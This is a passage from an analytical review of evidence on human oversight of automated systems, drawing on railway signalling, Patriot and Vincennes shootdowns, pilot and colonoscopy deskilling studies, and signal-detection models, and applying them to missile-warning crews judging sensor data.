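Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied six railway signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. Signallers decide which route each train takes and in what order trains go through junctions. The six worked in a training simulator with three systems that British signallers already used. In the first, they set every route by hand. In the second, the computer repeatedly set routes that the signaller had chosen. In the third, the computer used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains.

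Each session lasted half an hour. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it. The simulator scored the whole session against the timetable. Signallers averaged 75 percent when working by hand, 82 percent with the intermediate system and 85 percent with the most automated one. Workload fell with each step up in automation.

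With the most automated system, the signallers also sat back and watched the screens for an average of about six minutes, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. After the platform closed, they sat forward and became more involved, and their reported workload roughly doubled, though it was still lower than with the other systems. Several also used a safety feature, meant for blocking off track, to stop the computer from choosing routes they didn't want.

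Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and they could not separate the scores from before and after the closure, so the higher scores might come mostly from the quiet first half. A researcher also announced the closure, so the signallers never had to notice it themselves. The experiment supports only the modest claim that experts can leave work to an automated system and resume it quickly once someone tells them there is a problem. An alarm tone may also bring a warning crew back to the work, but it signals only that the machine has detected something, not that the machine may be wrong.

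### Patriot crews in Iraq

Air-defence crews give a closer comparison, because their software classifies approaching objects and they may have only a minute to question the result. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar and computer detect, track and classify objects. The operators, who sit in a cabin near the radar, see mainly symbols on a map, along with details such as each object's speed and height. This is effectively a fused assessment, although most of the data comes from one radar. The crew can let the computer fire automatically or decide for themselves whether to fire.

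During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the British board of inquiry's report, reports that the computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

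The second was an American F/A-18, on 2 April. The usual account is that the Patriot system misclassified it as a ballistic missile, but in *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes that interference between radars produced a track of a missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not mean it to fire. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, so it fired interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready, and they hit the F/A-18. If Scharre is right, nobody at the battery made a final judgment about the track.

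The British inquiry found several causes, and only some of them had to do with the crew's skill:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq might have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment probably was not working, and the battery did not have the codes for one of the other ways of identifying it.
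- The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poorer view of the surrounding airspace.
- The rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles were not strict enough.
- The crew had trained to recognise general threats, but not to recognise false alarms.

A more skilful crew could not have fixed the faults in the software or the Tornado's equipment, but might have made up for them. An operator could have asked whether the object's speed and height fitted a missile, and where it had come from. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and the Iraqi air force did not fly during the war, though nobody could be sure of that on the fourth day. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have classified it differently.

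The Patriot crews had little encouragement to wait. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a large missile attack, when people could not have kept up, but in the Iraq war the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so even a very rare software mistake was likely to happen eventually.

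In *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, blames the Army for automating the system without thinking hard enough about what this left for the operators to do. He also blames its training, which relied mainly on set drills that taught crews to carry out procedures quickly but not to judge an ambiguous track. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had not fixed the problem or properly prepared crews for it.

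Hawley argues that a badly trained crew turns a supervised system into an automatic one, regardless of the official rules. A person who can't tell a good classification from a bad one can only approve whatever the system proposes. He also thinks that expertise takes much longer to develop than the Army's courses and frequent job changes allowed.

Nobody had properly taught the crews to recognise a false track, so his analysis should not be taken as evidence of skill decay. They had also been trained to trust the computer and fire early, so some of what looks like automation bias was obedience. These cases therefore do not show that professionals naturally stop thinking when a machine takes over.

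### The Vincennes

People can also misread correct data from a machine. While fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had access to correct data from the ship's Aegis system, which recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military signal. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort what they saw. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, which is close to the time a warning crew has. The displays also made it harder to tell whether a plane was climbing, because an operator had to compare successive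 altitude readings.

### From air defence to missile warning

Any lesson for warning officers from these shootdowns is an inference. The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews believed they were about to be hit, and both could fire. A warning officer does not launch anything but reports her confidence to other people, who can correct her report before anyone acts on it. She may also be less afraid for her own life, though she would still be tense.

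She may also have better evidence, such as the direct lines that showed the attack reported in November 1979 was false. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had had a good link to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were.

According to Hawley, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, and two of them, or about 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. The software did not have to be wrong often for this to happen, because there were few enemy missiles and many other objects in the sky. Nuclear attacks are rarer still, so however good warning software becomes, a peacetime report of a large attack is more likely to be an error than the software's overall record would suggest. A crew that has learned to trust that record may find this hard to believe.

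The inquiries investigated the tracks that crews fired at and contain much less about false tracks that other Patriot crews noticed and ignored, so the number of these successes is unknown. If there were hundreds, the crews were much better at catching the computer's mistakes than the two shootdowns suggest.

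## Does the skill of reading sensor data fade when a machine does the reading?

An officer who can't tell a rocket plume from a glint of sunlight may have forgotten how, or she may never have learned. Her mistakes would be the same either way, but the remedy would differ. A refresher may be enough if she once had the skill. Otherwise she needs to learn it from someone who has it, and by then those people may have retired.

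Most research on skill loss concerns airline pilots, and some recent studies concern doctors who search the bowel for growths. Fewer studies examine people who have worked with automation since the start of their careers. None of these studies tested warning crews, so any conclusion about their skills is inferred from other jobs.

The research also covers several different abilities. Handling an aircraft's controls is a physical skill, while recalling a procedure depends on memory. Reading a sensor trace depends mainly on recognising what a pattern shows. A warning officer also needs memory, but needs little manual skill.

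### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots use the term "raw data" differently. An airliner's flight director calculates how the pilot should move the controls to stay on the planned route and displays this as a command. To fly on raw data, the pilot switches the flight director off and works from the instruments, which show height, speed, heading and distance from the intended course. Those readings already come in feet and knots, so the pilot doesn't have to decide what a signal is. A pilot's raw data is therefore more like the direct lines that officers consulted in 1979 and 1980 than like infrared intensity over time.

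Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose unused cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. Reading a sensor trace takes judgement and accuracy, so on that pattern it would be one of the skills that fade faster.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found much the same in pilots. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental side of instrument flying, which includes remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal.

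Airline pilots with automated cockpits still fly, so their case is less clear. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

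Pilots flying on raw data still handled the aircraft mostly well. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, as often as pilots who steered by the flight director. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is a busy moment. According to the table of results, they missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director, although a sentence in the paper reverses the comparison.

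In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand on raw data. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots and also linked raw-data flying performance to practice and training.

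The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how far each pilot deviated on average. A pilot's flying can become noticeably rougher before it becomes unsafe. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in things besides practice, such as fatigue.

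Either way, handling is the ability that matters least to a warning officer, so the parts of Casner's experiment that tested thinking are more relevant.

The pilots first had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and guides it to each point along the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in the older method, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum permitted height. They still knew how to operate the old radio equipment. They made errors because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next.

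Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument faults and gave the pilots false readings. When a pilot's own altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working. The other five all left their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was faulty, 15 pilots noticed a problem, but only nine diagnosed it.

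In a third failure, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong because they all depended on the same blocked system. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

Most of these pilots were good at sensing that something was wrong but less good at comparing the suspect reading with an independent one. Officers used that kind of comparison to recognize that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. If warning officers resemble pilots, an officer who has relied on a fused assessment for years might feel uneasy about a report and still not think to check it against another sensor.

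It is harder to say whether automation had weakened these skills, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated the old way. The pilots might have made some of the same mistakes twenty years earlier. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes whether their minds were on the flight. One clue is that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

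The researchers think pilots lose the skill when they let their minds drift instead of following along while the computer navigates. But wandering thoughts could also have caused errors directly, with no loss of skill, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

People may not notice that they have lost a skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. All five manoeuvres fell below the standard required for an American airline pilot's certificate. Yet the pilots believed that they had kept a high degree of skill, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary. A warning officer's confidence that she can still read a trace would likewise be poor evidence of her skill.

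### Doctors who worked with an AI aid

Colonoscopy is closer to reading sensor data, because the doctor has to recognise something in an image. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI aid marks anything in the video that looks like a polyp. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

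*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such an aid at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the aid on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the aid arrived. The comparison covered about three months on each side and left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change so that doctors could get used to the aid. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

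Before the aid arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The estimated fall is six percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed from about six per 100 examinations. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

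### Did the AI cause the fall?

Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies before the aid was introduced and 1,382 after. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues discuss the suspension as a possible confounder. They had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred.

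The results with the aid switched on add to this doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the aid was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Randomised trials had led people to expect a gain of about eight points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would lower both later rates, with the aid on and with it off.

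Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks so good in trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have already got worse from using it on other days. This could be true, but it does not explain why doctors with the aid did no better than the same doctors had done without it. That would happen only if the aid gave little help or the doctors did worse even when it was on.

The fall was also very uneven. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection fell by 12.1 points from 39.7 percent. That drop may partly reflect regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three months whatever happens in between. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would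 have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so the result may depend heavily on a few individuals.

Other researchers have been cautious for similar reasons. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible causes. Its search found only this one study with direct evidence of lost skill in clinicians.

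### Did the doctors forget anything?

Even if the aid did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI in the later period, about a fifth fewer than before. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like while they were still looking for adenomas on many of their working days.

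Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes moved less when an aid was searching for polyps, and a mammography experiment in which physicians detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. These are changes in how hard people look, so by the definition used for warning officers they are closer to complacency than to skill decay. A doctor might reverse them as soon as she knew she would be working without AI.

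Critics who wrote to the journal accepted the result more readily than its interpretation. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". A doctor whose aid reliably spots polyps may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless unless the institution fails to maintain skills that people will need when the machine is absent or misleading. That exception is the main concern for a warning crew, because its officers matter most when the software is wrong.

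Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, worry that a doctor with an aid may end up "basically looking for AI markings and not for polyps." This would be especially risky for serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas and were not counted in the Polish study's detection rate. A warning officer could develop a similar habit if her software is good at recognising certain missiles and she gradually stops looking for anything else.

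Budzyń and two of his co-authors were more cautious in their reply than they had been with the press. The Hospitalist had quoted the researchers as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior." They now called the study hypothesis-generating and said that better trials should establish whether the effect was genuine. They also agreed that the effect might be larger for serrated polyps, and that there was too little evidence about inexperienced doctors, a concern Kyle Lam had raised in a third letter.

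### A later trial in Norway

A better trial followed within a year, and one of its researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

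The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

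The experienced Norwegians showed no significant change at any stage. Three of the six did better after the aid was removed than before it was introduced, and three did worse. The range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss. But it is larger than the Polish study, compares the same doctors over a longer period, and shows no sign that they lost skill.

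Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but last only as long as doctors keep using AI. This also fits the idea that the doctors were looking less hard rather than losing an ability.

The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the aid than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to be affected. Also, if the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas, a trial that ignored polyps under five millimetres could not have detected the same loss.

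Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began to use AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Over three years, the doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

The colonoscopy results may understate how much skill a warning officer would lose if she read only a fused assessment. The Polish doctors kept examining patients unaided, and even with the aid on, a doctor still sees the whole video with marks on it. An officer whose console shows no sensor readings gets no practice reading them.

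### People who never learn

Bainbridge described this problem in the early 1980s, when many automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. In her view, people acquire working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and finding out whether it was right, and operators who are taught it as classroom theory will not understand or remember much of it.

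If she is right, an automated system looks safer in its early years than it is. The first supervisors catch its errors with skills they learned before it existed, and managers conclude that supervision works. The weakness appears only after those supervisors leave. A trial of new warning software with veteran officers could mislead in the same way, because it would not show how officers trained entirely on the new system would perform.

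Bainbridge reported a worry but did not measure the effect. Kessel and Wickens's 1982 experiment gives the worry some support. It found that learning by controlling made people better monitors, although it tested control of a moving system rather than interpretation of a signal. A warning officer could do the equivalent by judging a signal herself before seeing the software's answer. She would plausibly learn more this way than by approving the answer, but the experiment did not test this.

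Gan and Gan describe a more recent experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which AI assistance affected how people learned a programming library. The effect varied with how each person interacted with the AI. Participants were learning tools and rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about perception.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the foundations of expertise in it. The paper bases this argument on research on critical thinking and automation, and does not track learners over the years it takes to become an expert.

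Trainees who read images with a machine's help perform better while they have it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that five trainees found adenomas in 51.5 percent of patients when they used an aid and in 27.2 percent when they did not. The trainees performed only 33 examinations with the aid, and the researchers did not test how well they later worked without it.

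The Norwegian trial did test this. Its less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the aid. They scored 36.3 percent after losing it, but by then they were seeing older patients, who have more polyps. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the doctors were about where they had started, so using the aid had not made them better at finding polyps themselves.

By then, these doctors also had about 17 months of further experience, and they seem to have learned little from that either. The aid may have prevented them from improving, or they may have already learned most of what practice could teach, since each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, which could have settled this. The result is also imprecise because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations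 in the last phase.

The trial is still the closest of these studies to the situation of a trainee warning officer, because it studied perceptual interpretation in people who were still learning. It suggests that working beside an accurate machine is a poor substitute for being taught to recognize the patterns it detects. But the trial did not study complete beginners, who might be affected more.

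### How long would a warning crew keep the skill?

A warning crew may lose this skill more through staff turnover than through forgetting. If Buckley's crews are still as young as they were when Block 10 arrived, and people move on after a few years, soon hardly anyone on shift will remember the previous displays. The crew would then lose the skill even if each officer remembered everything she was taught.

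Skill can fade without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for its staff to practise and also uses an automated checker. As the checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation sensibly spends less on practice. In their numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the better one detects only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent for the organisation with the worse one. Gan and Gan chose the assumptions behind these figures for illustration, and they say that no existing evidence isolates the mechanism. The direction of the effect is plausible for missile warning, where commanders have many other uses for a crew's time.

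Their model assumes that people know when the checker has failed, so it may be too optimistic about a convincing false warning.

Crews at Buckley have one advantage over airline pilots who never navigate by hand, because real launches give them regular practice at recognising a rocket, provided that their consoles show its brightness. But good software would make false signals even rarer by removing most glints and fires before an officer saw them. People normally need experience of both real and false signals to tell them apart, so better filtering could weaken an officer's judgement of the few false signals that get through, even if she examined every real launch with care.

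The officer's judgement might also hold up better than a doctor's search during a colonoscopy. The doctor has to search a moving picture for something that may not be there, and the eye-tracking results suggest that searching is the skill that suffers when an aid does it. An officer who hears an alert already knows which signal to examine and only has to judge what it is. However, the pilots with the lagging altimeter also knew that something was wrong, and almost a third of them did not make the comparison that would have identified the problem.

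The Space Force could measure all this fairly cheaply by showing officers recorded signals from rockets, fires and sunlight, without the software's labels, and asking them to identify each one. If officers who had worked with the older displays did better than newer colleagues with as much time on shift, that would suggest newcomers were not learning the skill. If the same officers did worse a year later, they would be forgetting it. If even the veterans did no better than chance, the crews would not have had the skill in the first place.

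## Would raw data help an officer catch a machine's error?

How much raw data helps an officer catch a machine's error depends on where the error entered. Some errors leave no mark on the raw data, so even an officer who can still read a sensor trace will not catch them that way. Others are obvious in the trace, but they are just as obvious to anyone who telephones the right sensor site, which takes no skill in reading signals.

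### Where an error can enter

| Source of the error | Examples | Would raw data expose it? | Would a call to another site do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless source resembles a missile | The Moon in 1960; sunlight on clouds in 1983 | Sometimes | Yes, if the site has a different view and could already see a real missile |
| Software misclassifies good readings or combines them wrongly | The Tornado that a Patriot computer classified as a missile in 2003 | Often | Sometimes, but the site may use the same software |
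| A fault or test message enters after the sensor | The American alerts of 1979 and 1980 | Yes, if the data bypass the fault | About as well, and with no need for raw data |
| Someone feeds false signals into the sensor | None of the incidents described so far | Rarely | Yes, unless the attacker has reached that site too |

Sunlight reflected off a cloud is a real source of infrared, so a satellite that reports it is working properly. Raw data help if the software missed something in them that distinguishes the reflection from a rocket. For example, a reflection stays on the cloud and fades as the angles between the Sun, the cloud and the satellite change, but in three minutes it may not change enough for anyone to tell the difference.

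A second satellite at another angle would probably not detect the same glint, and its crew could report that in seconds. Radar evidence would be more convincing but may come too late for the first report. A call to the crew of the same satellite provides no independent check, but it may help an officer at NORAD who has no raw data, because she can draw on the judgement of someone who does.

Raw data are most useful when the software misreads a good signal, because the data then contain evidence against its answer. If a particular space rocket is new to the software, it might label the rocket as the most similar missile. An officer who looked at the brightness curve might notice that it matched nothing she had seen before. She would then know not to rely on the label, even though she couldn't identify the rocket herself.

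An officer may not need raw data to catch an error in how a system combines its sensors. In Scharre's account of the American F/A-18 shot down in 2003, interference between radars created a track for a missile that did not exist. A list of what each radar had detected by itself might have been enough to raise doubts.

Cold War crews caught faults that arose after the sensor by checking the sensors' direct lines. Raw data would also have exposed these faults, but only if it had reached the officer by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment.

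Forged raw data could mislead an officer. Falcone and colleagues discuss spoofing, in which an attacker injects false data into a computer system, either to hide real missiles or to create imaginary ones. They expect a major nuclear power to prefer hiding its missiles, so that the other side has less time to respond. A weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two nuclear powers.

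If the false data enter after the sensor, an officer can catch them the way she would catch a test message. If they enter at the sensor, the raw data will contain the forgery, and studying a good forgery carefully will only make her more confident that it is real. She might still catch a crude one, such as a replayed recording of an old launch, which could show the wrong clouds.

A site with a different kind of sensor offers a better check, although Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker might send a convincing false signal through several systems. Raw data and the telephone help little against hidden missiles, because without an alert the officer has no particular reason to look or call.

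The main advantage of raw data over a telephone call is that it can help sooner. In the first minutes after a launch report, there may be no second sensor that could have detected a real missile. If so, staff at other sites have nothing to add, and the officer can either examine the readings behind the report or accept the software's conclusion.

### Two readers of one sensor

The officer's reading may not be a fully independent second opinion. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a similar arrangement in automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. An automatic monitor follows preprogrammed rules to decide whether conditions are normal and alerts a person, whom they call an alerted monitor. Gan and Gan note that the model allowed the person and the machine to observe partly correlated information.

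The analysis uses signal detection theory, which describes any detector by its sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference, in standard deviations, between the detector's average readings for a real signal and for noise. A detector with a d′ of zero can't distinguish signals from noise. The criterion is the reading above which the detector reports a signal. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats a person with an automated aid as two such detectors and notes that if their readings were perfectly correlated, one detector would be redundant.

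An officer and a program that use data from the same satellite are both affected by its noise, its blind spots and whatever was in its view. A reflection that looks enough like a rocket to cause a false alarm in the program is more likely than an average reflection to fool the officer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the program mistakes one reflection in 100 for a missile and the officer would mistake one in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one reflection in 1,000. But the reflections that the program gets wrong look unusually like missiles, so she might misread six in ten of them. Both would then be wrong about six reflections in 1,000.

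The size of the loss can be calculated if the noise follows a normal distribution. Let d₁ be the program's sensitivity, d₂ the officer's, and ρ the correlation between their noise. An ideal combination of the two readings has a sensitivity whose square is:

d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The second term is the officer's contribution. Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 3 and the officer has a sensitivity of 1.5. Their combined sensitivity is about 3.35 with no correlation and 3.10 with a correlation of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5 it is exactly 3, so she adds nothing, even though her reading alone would be much better than chance. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (2026), a paper about combining electrical and mechanical sensors, describes the same result, with the second sensor useless at this point "however strong it is alone."

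The same paper shows that a second reading helps most when it shares the first one's disturbance but not its signal, because a program or person can then subtract the disturbance. For a warning officer, a useful second reading might be the brightness of the cloud next to the suspected missile. Sunlight would probably brighten both patches, while a rocket would brighten only one. She could compare the two if her console showed the infrared picture around the detected spot, but not if it showed only the spot's brightness.

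Adding people has a limited effect. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) shows how an ideal group's performance depends on the number of detectors, their sensitivities and the correlation among them. If all readers are equally good and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula implies that even an unlimited number can do no better than two independent readers. The second operator and the crew chiefs at Buckley apparently all look at data from one system, so they may add less than their number suggests.

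*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* supports the general point with an experiment in which people used an automatic alarm to help them watch a system for abnormal states while doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored information that was dependent, partly independent or fully independent. Their joint sensitivity fell as the information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which the author thought were probably closer to real life.

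If the program has a bad rule for classifying rockets, the officer can still read the same data without using that rule. Her reading is therefore most useful for catching software errors and least useful when the sensor's signals are misleading. But this assumes that she judges the data independently, and she will usually see the program's answer before she looks at the data.

### What people do with the evidence

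Several experiments have tested whether people cope better with a machine's errors when it gives them information instead of recommending an action. Crocoll and Coury tested this in 1990 with a simulated air-defence task, in which the aid either described an aircraft's status or recommended an action. Errors in the recommendations harmed performance more than errors in the status information.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a later military experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Participants made command-and-control decisions with one of four aids. One aid supplied information, and the other three supported the decision itself to different degrees. Every aid helped when it was right, but when the advice was wrong, people decided less accurately than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended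 one best option.

Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment divided 27 pilots equally into three groups. One group had no aid, one had a display that identified the icing condition, and one had a display that also told them how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. Wrong information did more harm when it came with a command, and it was especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that the aid was wrong, but many followed it anyway. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless the aid is perfectly reliable, a display of the aircraft's status may be safer than one that gives commands.

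These results support a narrower claim than the one sometimes drawn from them, that people should be given raw data. The "information" was often itself a conclusion. A display that identifies wing icing interprets the sensors first, as a fused assessment does. Pilots who received a wrong identification still did worse than pilots with no aid. The closest thing to raw data in the experiment was the feel of the aircraft, which every pilot had, and it did not protect them.

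*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar pattern among people looking for aircraft on conflicting paths. Those with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

The experiments are a reason to remove "high confidence" from a warning officer's screen, because the phrase comes close to recommending what she should report. They don't show that she would make good use of an infrared trace. To find that out, researchers have to give people access to the underlying readings and record whether they open them.

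### Opening the data and following the machine anyway

Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments in which engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, an alarm came on, and the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They could check tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only ten seconds, so the researchers could see which readings each student had opened. At the same time, the students had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

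In the first experiment, 56 students trained in one session of four and a half hours and passed a test on identifying each fault. The next day, the researchers divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked by hand. The second group's aid diagnosed the fault, the third's also listed what to do, and the fourth's also carried out those steps once the student approved. The researchers warned the students with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

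The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row over three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed one. In the manual group, 13 of the 14 students identified that fault correctly, so the readings and training were good enough to diagnose it. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and the other seven had skipped something. The students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on earlier faults, when the aid was right. Those who missed it seem to have checked the readings without taking in what they saw, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing."

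The type of aid made no clear difference to how often students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six accepted it from the simplest aid, seven from the one that recommended actions and five from the most automated one. Each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a machine's diagnosis is safe because a person makes the decision.

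The second experiment tested whether the students had failed to take in the readings. It used 88 new students and only the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown.

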